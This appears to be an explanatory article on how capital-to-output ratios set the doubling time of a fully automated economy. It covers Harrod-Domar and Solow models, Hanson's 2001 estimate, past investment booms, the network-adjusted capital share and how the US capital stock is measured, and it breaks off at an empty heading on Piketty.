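# Capital-to-output ratios and the doubling time of a fully automated economy

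## The basic calculation

The capital-output ratio is the value of the lasting things an economy has made for use in production, such as machines, buildings, power lines and computers, divided by the value of what it produces in a year. In rich countries the ratio is roughly three, though it depends on what statisticians count. Economists have used it since the 1930s to connect saving with growth, first in the theory of booms and slumps and later in planning for poor countries. A more recent use is estimating how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work.

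Under full automation, machines can do every task that production needs, so growth no longer depends on adding workers. The economy can then grow as fast as its machines can build more machines. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of growth models, describes the key quantity as "how many machines a machine can build per year". If capital is worth three years of output, a machine can build one third of a machine per year.

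Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that an automated robot stock would first double in around a year. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry per unit of its own output. Binder finds a doubling time of 1.1 years, assuming free labour, today's running hours and reinvestment of all output. The simplest calculation needs only three numbers and gives a doubling time of a little over two years.

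### Stock, flow and wear

Capital is a stock, an amount that exists at a given moment, while output is a flow, an amount produced per year.

A bakery's capital stock, K, is the value of its building, ovens and van, say $300,000. Over a year it sells bread for $180,000 and uses up flour, electricity and packaging worth $80,000, so its output, Y, is $100,000 a year. The flour is subtracted because it is already counted in the miller's output. The capital-output ratio, v, is $300,000 divided by $100,000 a year, or three years.

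A capital-to-output ratio is measured in years here, and the unit is easy to omit even though the number depends on it. In *An Essay in Dynamic Theory*, Harrod (1939) imagined a machine worth 48 pairs of shoes that raises a factory's output by one pair a month. Its ratio is 48 months, or 4 years.

The depreciation rate, δ, is the share of the capital stock's value lost each year to wear, ageing and obsolescence. Suppose the bakery's ovens, vans and other capital depreciate at 5%, which costs it $15,000 a year. In the US accounts that Binder uses, equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and structures 2–4%. A stock of five parts structures at 3% and one part equipment at 15% loses 5% a year on average.

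The last quantity is the reinvested share, s, which is the fraction of output spent on capital goods, including replacements. If the owner spends $20,000 of the $100,000 on equipment and building repairs, s is 20%. The first $15,000 offsets the year's wear, and the other $5,000 increases the bakery's capital from $300,000 to $305,000, or by 1.7%. If the owner needed no income and could reinvest the whole $100,000, capital would grow by $85,000, or 28%.

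### From the ratio to the doubling time

A bakery can buy its ovens from another firm, but an economy without foreign trade has no outside supplier, so the output it reinvests must itself consist of capital goods such as ovens, vans and buildings. The arithmetic is otherwise the same as for the bakery and takes four steps.

1. Each year the economy adds sY of new capital and loses δK to wear. The capital stock therefore changes at the rate dK/dt = sY − δK.
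2. By the definition of the ratio, Y = K/v. Putting this into the first step gives dK/dt = (s/v − δ)K.
3. Dividing both sides by K gives the growth rate of the capital stock: **g = s/v − δ**. As long as v stays the same, output grows at this rate too.
4. A quantity growing continuously at rate g multiplies by e^(gt) in t years. It has doubled when e^(gt) = 2, which happens after ln 2/g, or **0.693/g**, years.

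This is the textbook AK model, named after its production function Y = AK, in which each unit of capital always yields A units of output. *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (2016) gives the model's growth rate as sA − δ, which is the same formula with A in place of 1/v. Trammell and Korinek also write it for capital that replicates itself.

The main case assumes that capital is worth three years of output, the economy reinvests all its output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. The growth rate is then g = 1/3 − 0.05 = 0.283, or about 28% a year, and the doubling time is 0.693/0.283, or about 2.4 years. The 28% is a continuous rate. Over twelve months, output grows by about 33%, because machines finished in January are making other machines in February.

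Compounding is also why the answer is less than three years. Capital worth three years of output would take three years to copy itself only if every new machine stood idle until the whole copy was complete. Forethought's first rough estimate ignores compounding. Physical capital in US manufacturing in 2022 was worth about 2.1 times the value the sector produced that year, and Forethought takes this to mean a doubling time of about two years. With compounding, the same ratio gives 1.4 years before any allowance for wear. Forethought treats its two-year figure as naive and, after rough adjustments for construction time, labour costs, night-time running and better management, settles on a year or less.

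### Gross and net output

With a capital-to-output ratio of three, people often calculate a doubling time of 2.1 years instead of 2.4 because they multiply 0.693 by three and leave out depreciation.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what "output" meant in the ratio. Gross output is everything produced in the year, including goods that merely replace worn-out capital. Net output excludes those replacements. The bakery's gross output is $100,000 and its net output is $85,000, so its capital is worth 3.0 years of gross output or 3.5 years of net output. Either measure gives the right doubling time if used consistently. With the gross ratio, one divides 1 by the ratio and then subtracts the 5% to get the growth rate. The net ratio already accounts for wear, so multiplying it by 0.693 gives the doubling time directly, which is 2.4 years.

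The figure of 2.1 years is correct for an economy whose capital is worth three years of *net* output. That economy's gross ratio would be about 2.6, so its machines are more productive than the bakery's. The error comes from taking a ratio based on gross domestic product from the national accounts and putting it into the net formula. It is easy to miss because both results are a little over two years.

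Leaving out depreciation causes a much larger error when the reinvestment rate is lower. With s = 20% and the same v and δ, growth is 0.0667 − 0.05 = 0.0167, or about 1.7% a year. The economy then doubles in about 42 years, close to the pace of a rich country today. Without depreciation, the formula would give a doubling time of about ten years.

The table gives doubling times in years for other values of the ratio, with wear at 5% throughout.

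| Capital-output ratio (v) | s = 100% | s = 50% | s = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 14 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 42 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 9.2 | No growth: investment only replaces wear |
| 5 | 4.6 | 14 | **Capital shrinks** by 1% a year |

If all output is reinvested, each extra year on the ratio adds about a year to the doubling time, so whether v is two or four determines whether the economy doubles in a year and a half or three and a half years. Consuming more and reinvesting less lengthens the doubling time more than proportionally. Halving the reinvested share at v = 3 raises it from 2.4 years to 5.9, because capital wears out at the same rate while investment halves. Capital grows only when s is larger than v times δ. At a ratio of four and 5% wear, that means reinvesting more than a fifth of output.

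### Harrod, Domar and the planners

The formula comes from two economists who were working on other problems. In 1939 Roy Harrod was trying to explain the trade cycle, the alternation of boom and slump. His "fundamental equation" sets growth equal to the saved share of income divided by the capital needed per unit of extra output. This follows because what a community saves in a period equals what it adds to its capital, and what it needs to add equals the rise in output times the capital required for each unit of that rise. In Harrod's example, an economy that saves 10% of its income and needs capital worth four years of output grows at 2.5%. The equation has no separate term for wear because saving here means the net addition to capital.

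Harrod called the result the "warranted" rate, at which producers are satisfied with how much they made and ready to place orders that keep growth at the same rate. Growth at this rate is unstable. If output grows faster, firms run short of stock and equipment, so they order more and push growth further above the warranted rate.

Evsey Domar reached an equivalent equation in 1946. Investment adds to spending now and to productive capacity later, and Domar asked how fast it must rise for spending to keep up with capacity. His answer was the saving rate times the output that a unit of new capital can yield. Boianovsky (2015) explains in *Beyond capital fundamentalism* that this was the growth rate an economy would need to avoid idle factories, not a forecast of the growth it would get. In Domar's setting, a high saving rate was mostly a danger, because demand might fail to keep pace with capacity.

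Planners in the 1950s used the equation in reverse, to find how much investment a poor country needed to reach a target growth rate. They multiplied the target by the incremental capital-output ratio, which is the investment made in a period divided by the rise in output that followed. Easterly (1999), in *The Ghost of Financing Gap*, reports that over 90% of the World Bank's country economists still used some version of the method. For Uganda in 1996, they combined a growth target of 7% with a ratio of 3, which implies investing 21% of output. This incremental ratio of 3 is different from the capital-to-output ratio of 3 in the main case. If the 21% includes replacement investment and capital depreciates at 5% a year, 7% growth corresponds to a capital stock worth only 1.75 years of output.

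The formula did badly at short-run forecasting. Easterly tested it against data from many countries and rejected the fixed link between investment and growth on which it depends. The standard growth model of Robert Solow offers a theoretical reason for this failure, because in it the growth of the workforce and of technology sets the long-run pace, and the capital-output ratio adjusts to fit. Boianovsky records that Domar later took a similar view, thinking the incremental ratio more likely to be a passive result of saving and technical progress than a cause of growth.

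The match between the 42-year case and a present-day rich country shows only that the four numbers are consistent with one another. Rearranged, the formula reads v = s/(g + δ), so an economy that invests 20% of output, loses 5% of its capital a year and grows at 1.7% for reasons other than investment will settle at a ratio of three. The match does not show that the country could grow at 28% by reinvesting all its output, because without more workers each additional machine would add less than the one before. The formula works as a forecast in the main case only if the economy is fully automated.

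Its application to automated economies has no clear single author. Forethought thanks Constantin Arnscheidt and Damon Binder for bringing the approach to its attention. Two years earlier, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) had published a similar calculation in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, in which an economy divides its investment between ordinary capital and AI workers, and both stocks wear out. They find that if an AI system that replaces one worker costs about $15,000, growth passes 30% a year at a saving rate of only about 20%. This is far above the 1.7% in the table because cheap artificial labour raises the output of each dollar of capital in their model, whereas the main case holds the capital-output ratio at three. Ignoring wear, growth of 30% from a saving rate of 20% implies a ratio of about 0.67, counting AI workers as capital.

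That is one of several assumptions inside the number three:

- Somebody has decided what counts as capital, and including houses or public roads gives a higher ratio than counting private factories and equipment alone.
- One average stands for every industry, although an economy bent on growth would make far more machinery and far fewer restaurant meals than the one in the statistics.
- The figure describes an economy with human workers, so it includes neither the cost of the robots and computers that would replace them nor the extra output that cheap labour might get from existing machines.
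- Equipment keeps its present hours, idle nights and weekends included.
- Wear takes the same 5% a year however hard the machines run and whatever mix of machines and buildings makes up the stock.
- At s = 100%, nobody consumes anything.
- A new factory starts producing at the moment its builders pay for the materials.
- Ore, fuel and land cost no more for an economy many times larger, and no task is left that only a person can do.
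- Technology and relative prices stand still, so the next machine costs as much and yields as much as the last one.

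## Why capital can drive growth alone once labour is automated

The formula g = s/v − δ gives a steady growth rate only if the capital-output ratio, v, stays constant as capital accumulates. Robert Solow argued in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956) that v will not stay constant while production needs workers. Harrod and Domar had assumed that capital and labour combine in fixed proportions. In Solow's model, firms can vary the proportions, and if an economy adds machines faster than workers, each extra machine adds less output. Output then grows more slowly than capital, so v rises and s/v falls until all investment goes to replacing worn-out capital.

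### Adding machines to a fixed workforce

Economists usually show this with a Cobb-Douglas production function, Y = cK^(1/3)L^(2/3), where L is the amount of labour and c the level of technology. With these exponents, 1% more capital raises output by about a third of 1%, and 1% more labour raises it by about two thirds of 1%. In competitive markets the exponents also equal the shares of income that go to owners of capital and to workers, which are roughly a third and two thirds in a rich country.

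Suppose capital starts at 300 and output at 100 a year, so the capital-to-output ratio, v, is three. The workforce and technology stay the same, the economy reinvests all its output, and capital depreciates at 5% a year.

| Capital | Output per year | Capital-output ratio (years) | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 3.0 | 9.4% |
| 600 | 126 | 4.8 | 5.3% |
| 1,200 | 159 | 7.6 | 2.7% |
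| 2,400 | 200 | 12 | 1.1% |
| 5,160 | 258 | 20 | 0 |

With a fixed amount of labour, doubling output takes eight times the capital. This takes about 23 years even if all output is invested and none is consumed, compared with 2.4 years in the main case. Output never doubles a second time, because once capital reaches 20 times annual output, all output goes to replacing the 5% of capital that wears out each year.

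Even in the first row, where the capital-to-output ratio is still three, output grows only a third as fast as capital, which grows at 28% a year, as the basic formula predicts. Each dollar of capital goes with an average of 33 cents of yearly output, but part of that output comes from the people operating the capital. Adding a dollar of capital without adding people therefore raises yearly output by only 11 cents.

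Cobb-Douglas is a fairly generous assumption about how readily producers can swap capital for labour. It sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures this, at one, and Trammell and Korinek read the evidence as showing that today's elasticity is no higher. At an elasticity of one half, the economy in the table could never produce more than 150, however many machines it built. At zero, a new machine without an operator would add nothing to output.

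In real economies so far, capital has been able to grow in step with effective labour without its return falling. Effective labour keeps growing because the workforce expands and technology lets each worker do more. Trammell and Korinek put the contribution from technology at about 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution.

### Copying the worker along with the machine

In Solow's model, returns to capital diminish because the same workers get more and more equipment. Returns stop diminishing if the economy can also produce substitutes for the workers.

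If a firm has $300,000 of equipment and $100,000 of output per worker, the Cobb-Douglas shares imply that each worker earns about $67,000 and the equipment earns about $33,000, a return of 11%. If a robot could do everything a worker does, the firm could buy one with another $300,000 of equipment and produce another $100,000 of output. A third set would add the same amount. The only assumption about production is constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output.

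The growth rate of such an economy depends on what robots cost. Trammell and Korinek include a model in which owners choose between buying more equipment and buying robots. With the numbers above, and assuming both wear out at the same rate, the two are equally attractive when a robot costs $600,000, because saving $67,000 a year in wages is also an 11% return. A robot and its equipment then cost $900,000 together and produce $100,000 a year. The capital-output ratio is nine, the growth rate with full reinvestment is 1/9 − 0.05, or about 6%, and the economy doubles every 11 years. That is much slower than the main case, but the rate no longer falls as capital accumulates. Cheaper robots bring the ratio down towards three, if each robot works with as much equipment as the worker did. The main case therefore assumes that robots cost very little compared with their equipment.

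Trammell and Korinek also conclude from this model that automation can happen without robots getting cheaper. As long as somebody can build a machine for every task at some price, rising wages will eventually make those machines worth buying. Cheap, capable AI would make this happen sooner.

The simplest version of their account makes machines and workers perfect substitutes:

**Y = AK + BL**

Here L is a fixed amount of labour, B is what each unit of it produces, and A, as before, is the number of machines a machine can build per year. As K grows, AK grows in proportion and BL stays constant. If the two terms start out equal, labour's share of output falls from a half to a ninth after capital has doubled three times. From then on the economy behaves almost like the AK model in the basic calculation.

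Capital can drive growth alone even if it substitutes imperfectly for labour, as long as the elasticity of substitution is constant and above one. Output per machine then falls as machines accumulate, but levels off above zero. The economy keeps growing only if that level is high enough for investment to cover depreciation at the prevailing saving rate.

If the level of technology, A, rises, each doubling is shorter than the last. Trammell and Korinek also expect research to shift from inventions that make workers more productive, which are the most profitable while labour is scarce, to machines that copy themselves faster, which become more profitable once machines can do the work. A doubling time calculated from present technology is conservative because it leaves out these improvements.

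*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models an economy of hardware and software in which long-run growth follows the stock of computers and robots only under full automation. Under partial automation, growth still depends on technical progress in the tasks that people do. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital and labour may be complements at any given level of automation, as they are now, but production generates data that lets machines take over more tasks. Combined with investment, this process sends output to infinity in finite time. The two results are compatible because automation in the second model approaches completeness by itself. The disagreement is over whether the last tasks will be hard to automate, which is an empirical question about particular kinds of work.

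### Automating only the machine-makers

An economy could automate its mines, foundries, machine shops and building sites while people went on working in restaurants and hospitals. Trammell and Korinek treat this case by giving capital and consumption separate equations. Capital copies itself without labour:

**dK/dt = sAK − δK**

Here s is the fraction of the capital stock used to make more capital. People use the rest to produce consumer goods, whose output follows a Cobb-Douglas function with a capital exponent of, say, one third.

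Suppose each unit of capital used to make machines produces a third of a unit of new capital a year (A = 1/3), half of all machines are used this way, and 5% of capital wears out annually. The capital stock then grows at 11.7% a year and doubles in about six years. Consumption grows a third as fast, at 3.9%, and doubles in about 18 years. Workers continue to receive two thirds of the income from consumer goods. Capital still has diminishing returns in consumer sectors such as restaurants and hospitals, as in Solow's model, but no longer in making machines, so it keeps accumulating.

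Trammell and Korinek regard the constant labour share as a special case, because it depends on an elasticity of exactly one in consumer goods. With a lower elasticity, consumption soon grows only as fast as technology improves the work people do. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell argues that labour is much less likely to remain necessary for capital goods than for consumption. People may pay extra for a human musician, but few care whether a human smelted the steel in a crane. He also points out that capital goods have become markedly cheaper relative to consumer goods in recent decades, which standard models with a single "output" leave out.

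This case shows that the stock of machines and the economy as a whole can have different doubling times. A government interested in shipyards or drones would care about how fast the machines double, while households would notice how fast the economy does. The basic formula gives one number for both because it treats output as a single good that people can either consume or install as capital.

### Hanson's model of 2001

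In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Robin Hanson calculated a similar growth rate by a different method. He took a standard growth model and added computers that could do human jobs. At first these machines are too expensive for anyone to build, but their price keeps falling until they are as good an investment as ordinary computers. After that, the supply of labour can expand as fast as investors want.

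Hanson meant his inputs to be conservative. Labour has an exponent of 0.25, ordinary computers 0.02 and all other capital 0.5. The human population grows at 1.5% a year, general technology improves at 1%, and computer prices halve every two years. With these inputs, machine intelligence raises the economy's growth rate from 4.3% to 45% a year and shortens its doubling time from 16 years to 18 months.

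Most of the 45% comes from the falling price of computers. Hanson's growth rate after the change is

**(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.77) = 45%**

where 34.7% is the continuous yearly rate at which prices fall if they halve every two years, 0.27 is the combined exponent of labour and computers, and 0.77 is the sum of all three exponents. If computer prices stood still, the same expression would give 4.3%. Because the exponents add up to less than one, doubling every input raises output by only about 70%, and investment alone cannot keep this economy growing. Hanson chose that restriction so that the model would have a steady growth rate at all. In the AK model the exponents add up to one, and capital needs no help from technology.

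Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* lists Hanson's estimate among those consistent with a doubling time of about a year. This agreement gives less support than it seems to, because Binder holds technology constant, while Hanson ignores depreciation and construction time and gets rapid growth from hardware that gets cheaper every year. Hanson's figure is also sensitive to the model's assumptions. Raising the exponents by a fifth cuts the doubling time to less than six months, while leaving some jobs to people lengthens it to 27 months.

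### Past investment booms

No economy has run without labour, so the nearest thing to a test is the experience of several economies that invested very large shares of their output. The table gives rounded figures from national accounts, except those for the Soviet Union, which come from rougher Western estimates. The last column divides the investment share by the growth rate.

| Economy and period | Investment, % of output | Growth, % a year | Incremental ratio |
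|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1950s | 18 | 5.7 | 3 |
| Soviet Union, early 1980s | 30 | 2 | 15 |
| Japan, 1960s | 33 | 10 | 3 |
| Japan, 1975–1990 | 30 | 4.3 | 7 |
| Japan, 1990s | 30 | 1.3 | 23 |
| South Korea, 1970s and 1980s | 30 | 9.5 | 3 |
| South Korea, 2010s | 31 | 3 | 10 |
| China, 1990s | 37 | 10 | 4 |
| China, 2000s | 41 | 10.5 | 4 |
| China, 2010s | 45 | 7.5 | 6 |

All four started with an incremental ratio of three or four, which then rose. This appears to match Solow's prediction, but Easterly's work on the planners' version of the formula is a reason to be careful with it. Easterly looked country by country for a positive link between investment and later growth, with an incremental ratio in the normal range, and found it only in Israel, Liberia, Réunion and Tunisia. Given the aid Zambia received, the formula would have put its income per person above $20,000 by the mid-1990s,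 but the actual figure was about $600.

The incremental ratio can mislead because it is investment divided by growth. Anything that slows growth raises it, such as a bank crisis, a shrinking workforce or a bad harvest, even if new factories are as good as the old ones. It also includes replacement investment, which maintains the capital stock rather than adding to it. Japan's incremental ratio rose from 3 in the 1960s to 23 in the 1990s. Putting the same investment shares and growth rates into v = s/(g + δ), with 5% depreciation, gives a long-run ratio of capital to output of 2.2 for the 1960s and 4.8 for the 1990s. The same figures are therefore consistent with average output per unit of capital falling by about half. By the 1990s, most of Japan's investment went into maintaining an already large capital stock.

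### Scarce labour or waste

Automation would remove the cause of the slowdown if that cause was a labour shortage, but not necessarily if it was bad investment, which could also happen in an automated economy.

Alwyn Young's *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995) attributes slightly more of South Korea's non-farm growth between 1966 and 1990 to labour than to capital. Output outside farming grew at 10.3% a year, while capital grew at 13.7% and labour, counting longer hours and better schooling, at 6.4%. Weighted by their income shares, capital contributed about 4.1 percentage points of output growth, labour 4.5, and everything else 1.7. If capital had been the only contributor, output would have grown at around 4% a year, and the incremental capital-to-output ratio would have been around seven instead of three.

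The Soviet case is harder to interpret, and economists have argued over it for half a century. By the early 1980s Soviet capital was still growing at more than 6% a year while output grew at 2%. With a Cobb-Douglas exponent of one third on capital, 6% capital growth accounts for all of that output growth, leaving nothing for technical progress, which had been substantial in the 1950s. On that reading, the Soviet economy had become worse at using its resources. In *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), William Easterly and Stanley Fischer instead estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of about 0.4, at which the return on extra capital falls much faster than under Cobb-Douglas, and they found no slowdown in technical progress. The same data fit both accounts because a low elasticity and worsening management would each make output grow slowly despite rapid capital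 growth.

Easterly and Fischer still faulted the planners. They found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after accounting for investment and education. A low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour may reflect poor planning rather than engineering limits, for example when a planner fills a factory with machines that nobody has been trained to use. Robert Allen argues in *Farm to Factory* (2003) that both labour supply and planning mattered: the supply of underemployed farm workers ran out, and the state then spent heavily on refitting obsolete plants and extracting resources in Siberia.

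Fumio Hayashi and Edward Prescott's *The 1990s in Japan* (2002) attributes Japan's lost decade to slower productivity growth and a cut in the working week from 44 hours to 40. The shorter week directly reduced the supply of labour. The slower productivity growth may well reflect waste, since Japanese banks spent the decade lending to insolvent firms. In China, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow estimated in 2009 that allocating capital and labour among factories as efficiently as in the United States would raise manufacturing productivity by 30–50%. This large waste was also present during the years of 10% growth, so it cannot by itself explain the slowdown that followed. China's working-age population stopped growing in the 2010s, when the incremental ratio began to rise.

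No one has cleanly separated how much of the fall in returns comes from labour and how much from waste. Labour clearly matters in all four countries, but waste is large enough that robots would not reverse the whole fall.

China in the 1990s and 2000s is probably the most useful comparison. Labour was unusually easy to find because hundreds of millions of people could still leave farms for factories, and the incremental ratio stayed around four even as investment passed 40% of output. An economy with enough workers can evidently put two fifths of its output into capital goods for years without the return collapsing. But nobody has observed an economy reinvesting 80% of its output or growing at 28% a year. The fastest booms like this reached around 10%, and they took place in countries adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, which made good investments easier to find. An automated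 economy growing several times faster would have to allocate far more capital with less time to learn from mistakes.

### Measuring whether capital replicates itself

In a 2021 paper, William Nordhaus proposed tests that could warn economists that the labour limit is lifting, such as whether capital's share of national income is rising. He concluded that an economic singularity was not near. In an Epoch AI podcast in October 2025, Trammell compared using such tests to forecasting the weather by looking out of the window, because aggregate figures may not move until the change is under way. He proposed a more specific measure, the network-adjusted capital share, which became part of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* in 2026.

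The network-adjusted capital share of a product is the fraction of its price that eventually reaches owners of capital, including those along its supply chain. Trammell's example is a $5 cup of coffee. The café pays $1 in wages, its owners keep $1, and $3 goes on beans, cups and electricity. That $3 is divided in the same way among the suppliers' workers, their owners and their own suppliers, and so on down the chain. If half of the $3 eventually reaches owners of capital, the network-adjusted capital share of the coffee is $2.50 out of $5, or 50%.

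Following every dollar by hand would never finish, but input-output tables make the sum a matter of algebra. Each industry's share, n, satisfies

**n = k + Σ mᵢnᵢ**

where k is the part of a dollar of revenue that the industry's own capital earns, mᵢ is the part it spends on inputs from industry i, and nᵢ is that supplier's own share. There is one such equation per industry, and solving them together gives all the shares at once. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab treats a value of 100% as a complete self-replication loop. Trammell puts it more vividly: everyone on earth could die and the product would keep coming off the line.

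So far the series do not show this. In the podcast Trammell described the American figures as basically flat, with semiconductors split about evenly between capital and labour. In a June 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel he said the share was stable at around 50% in US computer and electronic products, and that in this sense nothing has yet been completely automated. The lab's July 2026 update shows that the share for electronics is flat or slightly falling, and that the highest share in any industry is below a peak from earlier in the century. The lab rates both as neutral evidence. It rates the rise in capital's share of income across the whole economy as strong evidence of transformation, although output growth is still around its historical average. Hanson had projected from long-run trends that the move to doubling times of one or two years would come around 2025.

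A rising aggregate share alongside flat network shares could mean that spending has moved towards industries that were already capital-heavy, rather than that machines are doing more of the work. The network share can also rise without more automation, because it measures payments to capital, which include profits from brands, patents and market power. A firm that raises its prices, for example, raises its capital share. Ordinary input-output tables count flour as an input but a tractor or a chip-making machine as investment. Unless the calculation adds those investment purchases back, a product's network share could approach 100% while people still built the machines that make it. The detailed American tables, the only ones that separate out semiconductors, appear every five years, which is slow for an early warning if what they are meant to detect doubles every two years.

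Nordhaus included a rising capital-output ratio among his signs of a coming singularity, but the Stanford lab left the ratio out because it could move either way. Firms may first build computers and data centres well before these produce much output, which raises the ratio. Once machines can drive growth by themselves and technology keeps improving them, each unit of capital produces more, and the ratio falls.

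## Where the figure of three comes from

The figure of three is a measurement of present-day economies. At the end of 2025, the fixed assets of the United States were worth $95.7 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026). GDP that year was $30.8 trillion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026), so the assets were worth 3.1 years of output. Most of those buildings and machines were not sold in 2025, so statisticians had to estimate their value.

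### Valuing what nobody has sold

*Types of Capital and Their Measurement* (Martin, Nakamura and Soloveichik, 2024) describes three ways to value capital: looking up its market price, adding up past investment and subtracting depreciation, or estimating its future earnings and discounting them to the present. Any of these works for a truck, which has a busy second-hand market. Sewers and software that firms write for themselves have no second-hand price, so national statisticians mostly work from past investment.

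Suppose a firm bought a van four years ago for $40,000. If vans lose 15% of their value a year, 52% of it remains. A new van of the same kind now costs $50,000, so statisticians value the old one at $26,100, not at the $20,900 that the original price would imply. For a whole class of assets the sum is

**K = p × [I₀ + (1 − δ)I₁ + (1 − δ)²I₂ + …]**

where p is today's price of a new asset, I₀ is the number bought this year, I₁ the number bought last year, and so on. Each class has its own depreciation rate. Adding up the classes gives the "current-cost net stock", which is roughly what it would cost today to replace everything in its present, partly worn condition.

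Martin and colleagues cite a proof that past investment less depreciation equals discounted future earnings if investors have perfect foresight and markets are competitive and frictionless. For real assets, the two can differ widely. The research cost of one successful drug, for example, is a poor guide to the value of its patent, because most drug research fails and a few successes pay for the rest. Cost is still a better measure than market value for the growth formula, which depends on how much output the economy must give up to build another unit of capital. The weak point of the cost measure is its assumed asset lifetimes, because statisticians write assets down on a schedule and seldom learn that a particular factory closed early or is still running at twice its expected age.

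### The American stock, part by part

The latest year with a full breakdown is 2024, when GDP was $29.3 trillion. The housing figure below comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Private and government fixed assets* (2025), and the others from the agency's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025). The parts don't add up exactly to the total because of rounding.

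| Part of the stock, end of 2024 | Value, $ trillion | Years of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 35.0 | 1.19 |
| Business structures | 21.2 | 0.72 |
| Business equipment | 9.3 | 0.32 |
| Private software, research and other intellectual property | 5.4 | 0.19 |
| Government assets other than housing | 20.7 | 0.71 |
| **Total** | **91.5** | **3.12** |

Machines are a small part of this total. The Bureau of Economic Analysis values all private business equipment at less than four months of GDP. Structures of every kind make up four fifths of the total. Roads, schools, sewers and other structures account for $17.6 trillion of the government's $20.7 trillion share.

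Housing is the largest item because the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Fixed Assets by Type* includes owner-occupied houses. GDP treats these owners as renting their homes to themselves, so the houses also contribute to output. A taxi is also a fixed asset, but the agency records a family's car separately as a consumer durable, even if it is the same model.

### What to include

An asset belongs in the growth formula if the economy has to make more of it to produce more. An analyst who removes an asset from the stock should also remove whatever it contributes to output.

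Excluding housing from the capital stock lowers the American ratio at the end of 2024 from 3.1 to 1.9. Actual and imputed rents make up roughly a tenth of GDP, and removing them from output as well raises the ratio to 2.1. This is a sensible ratio for estimating how fast an automated industrial base could expand, since robots do not need housing and people could stay in the houses they have. A forecast in which everyone's standard of living also doubles would need to include housing.

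The American figure excludes land, because nobody produced it and reinvestment will add little to it. William Larson, then at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, estimated that land in the contiguous states was worth about $23 trillion in 2009, or 1.6 years of GDP. If land were worth the same multiple of GDP today, including it would raise the ratio to about 4.7. A shortage of sites could still slow an automated economy, but that is a limit on what it can build, not part of the cost of building.

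Inventories, such as steel in a yard or parts on a shelf, add 0.13 years, which brings the ratio to 3.2. They are not lasting means of production, and the official capital stock leaves them out. But twice as many factories will need about twice as much material in inventory, and the economy has to produce the extra material.

Excluding intellectual property lowers the capital-to-output ratio, and there is a reason to exclude it: a second factory can use the same software and designs as the first. Intellectual property was worth $7.7 trillion at the end of 2025, or a quarter of a year's GDP, according to the Federal Reserve. Without it, the ratio is 2.9. That figure suits an economy making copies of its present factories, though one that kept improving its products would have to keep paying for research.

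Household cars, furniture and appliances were worth another $8.7 trillion, and including them would raise the ratio to 3.4. It is better to leave them out, because GDP doesn't count the services they provide to their owners.

Official definitions of capital may widen. In May 2026 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) published experimental estimates that treat data that firms produce for their own use as a capital asset, along with a framework for valuing people's knowledge and skills. Counting skills would add a very large but uncertain amount to the capital stock. Martin and colleagues note that estimates based on future earnings are much higher than those based on the cost of education.

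Another approach is to use a part of the economy that has data on both capital stock and output. American corporations outside finance had fixed assets of $26.2 trillion at the end of 2025. Their gross value added that year, according to the Federal Reserve, was $15.6 trillion. The capital-to-output ratio is therefore 1.7, or 1.9 with inventories. This method is much better than dividing all private business assets by GDP, which gives 1.2 but counts the output of houses and public schools as if business capital had produced it.

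However, corporations use public roads, ports and water mains, and an economy with twice as many factories would probably need more of them. If corporate output requires public structures in the same proportion as GDP does, including them adds 0.6 to the corporate ratio, bringing it to 2.3. Corporate capital also depreciates faster, at about 9% a year compared with a little over 5% for the whole capital stock, because equipment and software make up more of it.

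### A century of American ratios

Official figures for private and government assets go back to 1925, and those for GDP to 1929. Since 1950 the ratio of the total stock of these assets to GDP has stayed between about 2.6 and 3.3, while GDP in current dollars has risen a hundredfold. The ratio was lowest in 1966, climbed to 3.3 by 1980, fell to 2.7 by 2000 and reached 3.3 again in 2022.

The ratio varied more before 1950. It was 4.1 in 1933 and 2.3 in 1944. The 1933 ratio was high because GDP had fallen by almost half since 1929, while the value of the capital stock had fallen by only a fifth, leaving much of the country's plant idle. During the war, the same kind of plant was in heavy use. With 5% wear and full reinvestment, the 1933 ratio would give a doubling time of 3.6 years and the 1944 ratio 1.8 years.

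Arora (2026), the director of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, recommends the accounts for judging an industry's potential to surge production. They are a good guide to what plant exists and how old it is. But they measure the stock at replacement value, and plant of a given value can produce very different amounts of output depending on how hard it is run.

Official balance sheets give most other rich countries a ratio between about 2.5 and 4, with Japan towards the top. Part of the spread arises because statistical offices make different assumptions about how long assets last. An office that assumes buildings last 50 years will report a smaller capital stock than one that assumes 80. The rest comes largely from differences in investment and growth. Putting each period's investment share and growth rate into v = s/(g + δ), with 5% annual depreciation, implies that South Korea was heading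 for a ratio of about 2.1 in the 1970s and 1980s and 3.9 in the 2010s. For China the figure rises from 2.6 in the 2000s to 3.6 in the 2010s. In both countries the implied ratio was lower when growth was fastest, and it was within the rich-country range after growth slowed.

The date at which the capital stock is measured also matters more when the economy grows fast. The American figure of 3.1 divides the stock at the end of the year by output over the whole year. Using the average of the opening and closing stocks gives 3.0, which is almost the same. In an economy growing at 28% a year with a true ratio of three, the end-of-year method would give 3.4.

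### Piketty's ratios

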